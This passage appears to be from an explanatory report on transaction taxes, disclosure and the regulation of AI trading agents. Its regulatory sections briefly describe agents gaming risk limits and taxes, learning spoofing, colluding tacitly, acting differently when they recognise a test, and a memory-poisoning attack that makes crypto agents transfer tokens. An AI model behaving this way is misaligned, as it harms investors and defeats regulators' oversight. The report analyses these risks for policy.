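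Capelle-Blancard found that Italy's transaction tax was followed by a temporary fall in trading on the exchange, with no net effect on spreads and, if anything, slightly lower volatility. Trading off the exchange, where the tax rate was higher, fell substantially.

Italy doubled its transaction tax rates in January 2026. Teleborsa's *Tobin tax, nessun crollo dopo il primo raddoppio* (2026) reports no clear fall in trading, since taxed shares did about as well as exempt ones, apart from a few special cases. But 2026 was an exceptional year for the Italian market. In November, the government asked parliament to double the rates again.

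### Who paid, and how much the taxes raised

Investors who held shares overnight paid France's transaction tax, while high-frequency traders were effectively exempt. Even so, high-frequency traders' trading fell by 35%, more than any other group's. Colliard and Hoffmann attribute this to wider spreads, which made it less profitable for these traders to accept other people's quotes, and to there being fewer trades to profit from.

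Institutions that often traded also reduced their holdings of French shares, while those that rarely traded increased theirs. Colliard and Hoffmann suggest that this shift could improve how companies are run, because long-term owners have more reason to supervise managers.

The French tax raised €198 million between August and December 2012, less than half the pace the government had projected. Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, estimates that avoidance explains up to 60% of the revenue shortfalls in France and Italy. More recently, Italy collected €917 million in the first eight months of 2026, up from €472 million a year earlier, according to Teleborsa's *Tobin tax, Meloni conferma l'aumento* (2026). Since the tax rates had doubled, the value of taxed trades must have fallen by only about 3%, though without the rate increase it would probably have grown in such a strong market.

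None of these studies measured welfare. They give little support to the idea that a tax calms markets, but Dávila's argument doesn't depend on calmer prices. A tax could leave spreads and volatility unchanged and still prevent bets that make people worse off. Testing that would require knowing why people wanted to make the trades that the tax stopped.

### Charging for cancelled orders

Some taxes and fees apply to algorithms more directly. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, so Italy added a 0.02% tax on orders that a trader changes or cancels within half a second. The tax applies only if such orders make up more than 60% of the trader's orders in that share, according to Markets Media's *Volumes Predicted to Plummet as FTT Takes Hold in Europe*.

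Without exemptions, this kind of tax could easily hurt market makers more than the snipers who race to trade against their stale quotes. A sniper whose order goes through has cancelled nothing and pays no tax. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $100 each and their value rises by 1 cent. Changing the quote would cost $2 in tax, while leaving it unchanged risks a loss of only $1. The market maker would leave the stale quote in place and charge a wider spread to cover such losses.

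Italy exempts market makers, which avoids much of this problem but also leaves many cancelled orders untaxed. *The Impact of the French Financial Transaction Tax on HFT Activities* (Veryzhenko, Harb and colleagues, 2017) cites a government estimate that France's own tax on cancelled orders raised nothing in 2012. Traders may have stopped cancelling orders, which would be a success, or they may just have been exempt or stayed below the threshold. An AI trading agent that learned from after-tax profit could find ways to avoid such a tax by itself, for instance by waiting slightly more than half a second before cancelling.

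The Italian exchange also charges firms that send more than 100 orders for every trade. The fee is 1 to 2.5 cents per extra order, capped at €1,000 a day, which is very little for a large trading firm. Capelle-Blancard found that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. Exchanges use such fees partly to keep huge numbers of messages from slowing their computers, and a small fee may be enough for that.

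### Publishing news sooner

Disclosure is a more precise remedy for foreknowledge. A trader can't profit from knowing a fact early if everyone else already knows it.

In the copper example, if the mine's owner had reported the fall in production immediately, the agent would have had nothing to gain from its satellite images, and the company considering reopening another mine would have had the news six weeks sooner. But the cable maker would still have lost its chance to lock in a low copper price, because earlier disclosure doesn't prevent the Hirshleifer effect and can make it worse.

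The effect of a disclosure rule depends on who has to disclose. A mining company already knows how much copper it produces, so publishing the figure takes little extra research. But a trader who has to publish a discovery before trading on it might not do the research at all. Disclosure rules also do little against a company that lies, so they wouldn't replace an agent like the fraud finder.

Since 2000, an American rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure has required listed companies that give important news to analysts or investors to give it to the public too. A company can also comply by telling nobody, so the rule can make access to news more equal without making the news public sooner.

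As in the British and Michigan cases, releasing news to everyone at once can remove a head start, but fast computers can still react first.

A company can weaken that remaining race by publishing while the exchange is closed. Many investors then have hours to read the news, and their orders meet in an opening auction. Lopez-Lira and Tang's results fit this, since most of the reaction to overnight news had happened by the time the market opened. Some shares trade before the opening, though, so a smaller race can continue.

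### Does disclosure replace private research?

If companies publish more, traders have less to gain from research. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the resulting drop in research is simple to calculate.

Suppose uncertainty about an asset is 100 units and research can remove 50 of them. In the earlier example, traders bought research until outsiders, who saw only the price, faced 60 units of uncertainty. If the company publishes facts that remove 30 of the same 50 units, uncertainty falls to 70 before anyone buys research. Traders then buy just enough research to bring outsiders' uncertainty down to 60 again. Outsiders know no more than before, but by the model's formulas, about a fifth fewer traders pay for research. Disclosure leaves outsiders better informed only when it removes more than 40 units, and then nobody pays for research.

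The saving is useful if traders were paying to rediscover what the company already knew. If they also stopped finding things that managers didn't know, such as whether hospitals would buy a new drug, that would be harmful. The model has only one kind of information, so it can't show which research would disappear. Traders might also respond to better company accounts by spending more time on customers and competitors, which would make their research more useful to managers.

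### When AI can read every filing

AI agents that can read every filing make detailed disclosure more useful, because companies could release far more data than human investors have time to read. If many traders have similar models, being first to interpret a filing should earn less, and traders would go back to competing on connection speed unless the exchange uses an auction.

However, agents can also combine public facts to work out something that no company has published. Suppose five suppliers each report that sales to their largest customer have fallen. An agent that identifies the customer could predict its weak results weeks before the customer reports them. More disclosure by the suppliers would then give traders with good enough models new foreknowledge about the customer that other traders lack. This is an argument for making related companies report at about the same time, or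 for making the customer report sooner.

In Shimao's simulation, better analysis of public records made prices reflect more shared analysis and less new information. If that also happens in real markets, earlier disclosure could reduce spending on foreknowledge, but company managers would still learn less from prices. A regulator would need to check what traders stopped researching as well as how quickly prices reacted to the filings.

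## How regulators oversee AI trading agents

Few of the laws that apply to AI trading agents mention AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not trading. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for ordinary algorithms or human traders, mainly to keep markets orderly, stop deception and protect small investors. An agent can follow all of these rules and still profit by winning a speed race or by trading on news that everyone would have had an hour later.

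### Testing, limits and kill switches

The EU's rules are the most detailed. An investment firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and after any substantial update. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the peak trading activity of the past six months. Orders must fall within limits on price, size and number before they reach an exchange, and staff must watch the trading as it happens. The firm also needs a *kill switch* that can cancel all its open orders at once.

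The AFM notes that the same rules apply to self-learning algorithms, which must not behave in an unintended way. That is harder to guarantee for an agent that keeps learning, because it may act differently in June than it did when the firm tested it in January, even if nobody has changed its code. A firm could stop the agent from learning between tests, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to the market.

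Britain kept largely the same rules when it left the EU. American law relies more on brokers to screen orders. Since 2010, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. The rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch. For futures, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) leaves most of the detail to the exchanges.

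These controls are meant to prevent accidents like the one at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after it installed faulty software that sent millions of unwanted orders. The SEC fined it $12 million for not having adequate controls.

Limits on the size of single orders do little when the danger comes from many agents trading at once. If 10,000 people use the same model, and each sells $5,000 of a small company's shares on the same morning, every order is within the limit even though together they sell $50 million.

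An agent can also learn to stay within a limit without reducing the risk that the limit is meant to control. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives the example of *value-at-risk*, often defined as the loss that a firm expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Suppose an agent sells insurance against a crash, earning $10,000 on 199 days out of 200 and losing $3 million on the other. The position loses about $5,000 a day on average. But the $3 million loss comes on only 0.5% of days, so the 1% value-at-risk is zero. A 100-day test would miss the loss about 60% of the time.

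### Who answers for an agent's trades

Under EU rules, the firm is responsible for what its algorithms do, however complex they are. Britain goes further by making named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business, and regulators can fine or ban those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading went wrong, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*

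Responsibility is less clear when the agent belongs to a private individual. A customer who connects an agent to a Robinhood account has none of the testing duties that EU law places on an investment firm. The brokers that handle the order can check its size and price, but they may not know the strategy or which model chose it.

The AFM proposes that every agent able to send, change or cancel orders have a *sponsor-of-record*, a person or company that answers for it. Any agents it creates would inherit its regulatory status, so an owner could not avoid responsibility by letting one program set up another. The AFM also suggests that agents trading directly with each other might amount to an exchange, which would need a licence.

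Even when an agent has a sponsor, liability can be unclear. The AFM describes research in which attackers planted false instructions in the stored memory of crypto-trading agents, which could then transfer tokens without permission. The owner would be easy to identify, but a court might still have to decide whether the owner, the attacker or the company that built the agent should pay.

### Manipulation without a plan

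*Spoofing* means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they execute. Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares. It posts orders to buy 20,000, other traders see the apparent demand, and the price rises by 5 cents. The agent sells its shares for an extra $50 and cancels the buy orders. A reinforcement learner that tries this by accident will raise its estimate of that sequence's value and repeat it, even if it has no concept of deception.

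American law makes spoofing by an AI trading agent difficult to prosecute, because the offense requires an intent to cancel the orders. In 2011, the trader Michael Coscia used a program that placed large orders in futures markets and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified at trial that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy, and the jury convicted Coscia. If an agent had learned the same strategy from its profits, prosecutors would have had no such request to use as evidence of intent.

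Prosecutors would still have some options. Several American rules against fraud also cover recklessness, so a firm that saw its agent spoofing and left it running could be liable. The firm would be hardest to hold liable for the first few days, before anyone there has noticed the spoofing.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation handles this better because it covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals. A regulator can therefore act without proving intent, although criminal cases generally do require it. The regulator still has to distinguish spoofing from honest market making, in which firms also cancel most of their orders. One sign of spoofing is that the agent repeatedly cancels orders on one side of the market just after trading on the other.

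Agents also create new targets for manipulation. Someone could plant false posts where trading models are likely to read them, without placing any misleading orders. The AFM thinks the regulation's ban on "any other behaviour" that sends false signals may need a new interpretation to cover this.

The AFM describes a profitable strategy that is legal. A pension fund that buys a large block of shares in small pieces leaves a pattern in the market, and an agent can learn to recognise it and buy first. The fund then pays more, much as it would if its broker had leaked the order. But the agent has used only public data, so it hasn't broken the rules against insider trading. The AFM asks for further discussion and doesn't propose a ban.

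### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law in the EU, Britain and the United States prohibits agreements to fix prices, but generally allows firms to watch each other and independently decide not to compete hard. This distinction is reasonable because a firm can hardly ignore what its rivals charge. But the simulated traders in Dou and colleagues' experiments colluded without exchanging messages, so a regulator looking for an agreement would not find one.

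Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and making firms liable for the outcome. If two market makers both charge a spread of 5 cents and the regulator believes 3 cents would cover their costs, the firms would have to justify the other 2 cents.

The regulator may be wrong about those costs, however, because it can't see what the spread would be under competition. The firms may be using wider spreads to protect themselves against better-informed traders or to cover the risk of holding shares in a volatile week. If they expect a lawsuit whenever spreads widen, they may stop quoting when people most need to trade.

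A more cautious regulator could treat the result as a reason to investigate. It could put copies of the two agents in a simulator, force one to undercut the other, and see whether the other retaliates. Dou and colleagues used a similar test. The regulator's test would catch agents that punish competition but miss those that charge too much because of biased learning. Brunnermeier warns that some language models behave differently when they recognise a test, so for them, a lack of retaliation in the simulator would be weaker evidence that they don't retaliate in real markets.

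Brunnermeier also proposes requiring a variety of AI designs, because similar agents may coordinate more easily. Variety could also reduce the errors that agents share. The requirement would be expensive for small firms, which can rent a popular model but can't build their own.

### What authorities did in 2026

ESMA's February briefing on algorithmic trading explains how national supervisors should apply the law but can't add to it. The AFM's April study is also non-binding. The AFM describes it as exploratory, and its ideas about sponsors, records and joint stress tests are priorities for debate.

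A British parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank disagreed in a letter that lawmakers published in April, and said it was running simulations and working with other countries to understand how agents might affect trading. The simulations would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

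Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told an ECB conference in Sintra in June that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably can't approve everything an agent does (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank was running experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent lead to herding.

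Breeden also asked whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models cause a meltdown, and whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She announced no new rules. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Hall's public statements have become more specific. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time and would normally raise any concerns with the firms first (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The statements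 are compatible because the first was about risks at the time and the second was about what agents could do.

The Financial Policy Committee's assessment that month looked at agents that react to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The ECB has focused on institutions' dependence on the same suppliers. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns about heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the review, found that using the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The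 ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said in the autumn that most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy but that agents were gaining discretion over trading strategies, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

US lawmakers sent questions to the SEC after Robinhood launched its agent tools, and the CFTC held a forum on autonomous agents on 28 October. These steps can lead to rules, but they do not themselves change what brokers or agents' owners have to do.

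### When agents understand people better than people understand them

Regulators usually assume they can understand a trader's strategy once they have enough information. Brunnermeier's paper for the Jackson Hole central banking conference in August 2026 considers a future in which this is no longer true.

Under *asymmetric understanding*, an agent can predict how people will react, while people systematically misread the agent. This differs from ordinary *asymmetric information*, where one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, such as next quarter's earnings, but both would understand it if they heard it. Brunnermeier illustrates asymmetric understanding with a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, and the asymmetry for that move disappeared once they saw why it was strong.

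In financial markets, prices would first become harder to interpret. If a share falls by 5%, an investor can learn something from the fall only if they know roughly why others are selling. People would also hesitate to buy after a fall they couldn't explain, leaving fewer of the buyers who normally stop a crash.

Kill switches offer only limited protection. A switch that cancels open orders leaves the firm's existing positions in place. If an agent has sold options and bought only half of the shares it needs to cover the risk, switching it off leaves half the risk uncovered. Switching off every agent at once could remove most of the market's liquidity. Agents could also learn to profit from automatic trading halts, for example by triggering one to shut out their rivals.

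Requiring a person to approve large trades provides someone to blame, but it doesn't always give anyone more control. Reviewers will stop reading carefully if they have to approve hundreds of trades, and they can't judge a trade if they don't understand the strategy behind it.

Brunnermeier proposes separate venues, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI agents malfunctioned, people could keep trading in the slow venue, and a regulator could temporarily let essential business move there. The slow venue would also keep some people in practice at trading. Brunnermeier accepts that separating the venues makes markets less efficient in normal times, and compares it to dividing a ship into watertight compartments.

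In the earlier example of a share worth either $99 or $101, the market maker needs a spread of 20 cents when there are ten informed customers and 90 noise traders. Suppose the informed customers all use AI, and 45 of the noise traders move to a slow venue that excludes AI. The market maker there would need no spread. In the AI venue, informed customers would make up 10 of the remaining 55 traders, so the spread would rise to about 36 cents. The noise traders who moved would save money, but those who stayed would pay more, and informed traders would have less to gain from research.

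The slow venue would have fewer buyers and sellers, and its prices could become stale. Keeping AI out would be difficult, because a person can ask an agent what to do and type in the order themselves.

The evidence that agents understand people better is mixed so far. Bots on Polymarket make money from human traders, but the language models in Galanis's experiment often failed to work out what other traders knew. Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for and expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks. Forcing traders into separate venues seems premature. Protecting the slower venues that already exist, such as the closing auction, would cost much less and might preserve part of the fallback.

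### Which sources of profit the rules reach

The table compares the main rules in force with proposals from the AFM, Breeden and Brunnermeier.

| Source of profit | Rules in force | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Early news | Bans on trading on inside information | None |
| Speed races | Fair access to exchanges' fast connections and limits on messages in the EU | None aimed at spending on speed |
| Other people's mistakes | Duties on brokers and advisers | Disclosures when AI tools give investment advice |
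| Spotting large orders | None if the trader uses only public data | More discussion |
| Manipulation | Bans on spoofing and false signals | Cover poisoned data and keep records of models |
| Collusion | Bans on agreements | Liability for outcomes, varied AI designs, batch auctions |
| Trading that destabilises markets | Testing, order limits, trading halts | Joint stress tests, market-wide guardrails, separate venues |

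Insider-trading law bars an executive from trading on earnings before their release, but not someone who predicts the same earnings from satellite images, even if neither trade creates social value. The law protects confidence in the market and a company's right to its own secrets, and trading early matters only because the information was secret.

EU rules on fast connections aim to make access fair. If every firm can buy the same connection on the same terms, none has a special privilege, but firms can still spend as much on speed as they stand to gain from it.

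Batch auctions are the only measure in the table that would do much to reduce this wasteful spending on speed, but Brunnermeier recommends them to prevent collusion. If an exchange clears trades together, at random times, and publishes less detail, colluding agents can't easily see which agent has stopped colluding or punish it quickly.

Breeden's question about agents' objectives could, in principle, lead regulators to influence those objectives more directly. They might require firms to give an agent no reward in training for a trade that a rival also tried to make within a millisecond. Exchanges could identify such trades from failed messages, as researchers did in London. The rule would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that trained its agent this way alone would lose money to the others.

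This gap has a reasonable defence. Financial regulators have mandates to protect investors and keep markets fair and stable, not to make sure that traders spend their money usefully. In most industries, we would not want a regulator to do that. Trading is unusual because so much of the profit can come from transfers, but a regulator who tried to ban "useless" research could easily ban some useful research too.

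### What supervisors would need to see

A supervisor investigating an agent needs to know who owns it, which model it uses and what data it reads. EU transaction reports already identify the client and include a code for the algorithm that chose the trade, but each firm makes up its own codes. If 50 firms run agents on the same language model, the reports list 50 codes with no visible link between them. When those agents all sell at once, a supervisor can't tell from the reports whether they shared an error or all had good reason to sell.

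The data sources that trading agents use also matter to supervisors. In April 2025, an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely reported that President Trump was considering a pause in tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the story. The AFM cites this episode to show how fast an unverified claim can spread through trading systems. A supervisor who knew which firms' agents read such posts could test how those agents would react to similar ones.

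The AFM wants firms to record each version of a model, when they retrained it, any change to its objective, and every time a person intervened. For language models, firms would also need to save the prompts and answers, because running the same prompt again may produce a different decision. Even complete records wouldn't fully explain a trade because, as Brunnermeier points out, a model's written reasoning is another output and may not describe what caused the decision.

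The firm doesn't hold all of the information itself. If a supplier changes its model without notice or keeps no logs, the firm may be unable to reconstruct what happened. The AFM therefore wants contracts to require suppliers to preserve these records.

Complying with these requirements can take a larger share of profit from small firms than from large ones. If record-keeping costs $300,000 a year, it takes 30% of the profit of a firm that earns $1 million and 0.1% of the profit of one that earns $300 million. Some small firms would leave the market, perhaps including the fraud finder and the bond dealer from the earlier comparison of four agents. The remaining firms would face less competition and could collude more easily.

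The AFM suggests asking less of well-governed systems and examining opaque ones more closely. This is sensible, but large firms with big compliance departments will find it easiest to look well governed. Exempting small traders could leave them with too little oversight, because thousands of small accounts can move a price if they run the same model. Brokers could report how many of their customers' agents use each model, which would cost far less than requiring every customer to keep detailed records.

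Regulators can expect trading firms to resist disclosure, as they did in the United States. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed that some trading firms keep their source code available for government inspection without a subpoena. Firms objected that their most valuable secrets might leak, and the CFTC dropped the whole plan in 2020. An identifier for the owner and model version would reveal much less. It would probably also give supervisors more information about agents that learn, because those agents' strategies aren't written in the source code.
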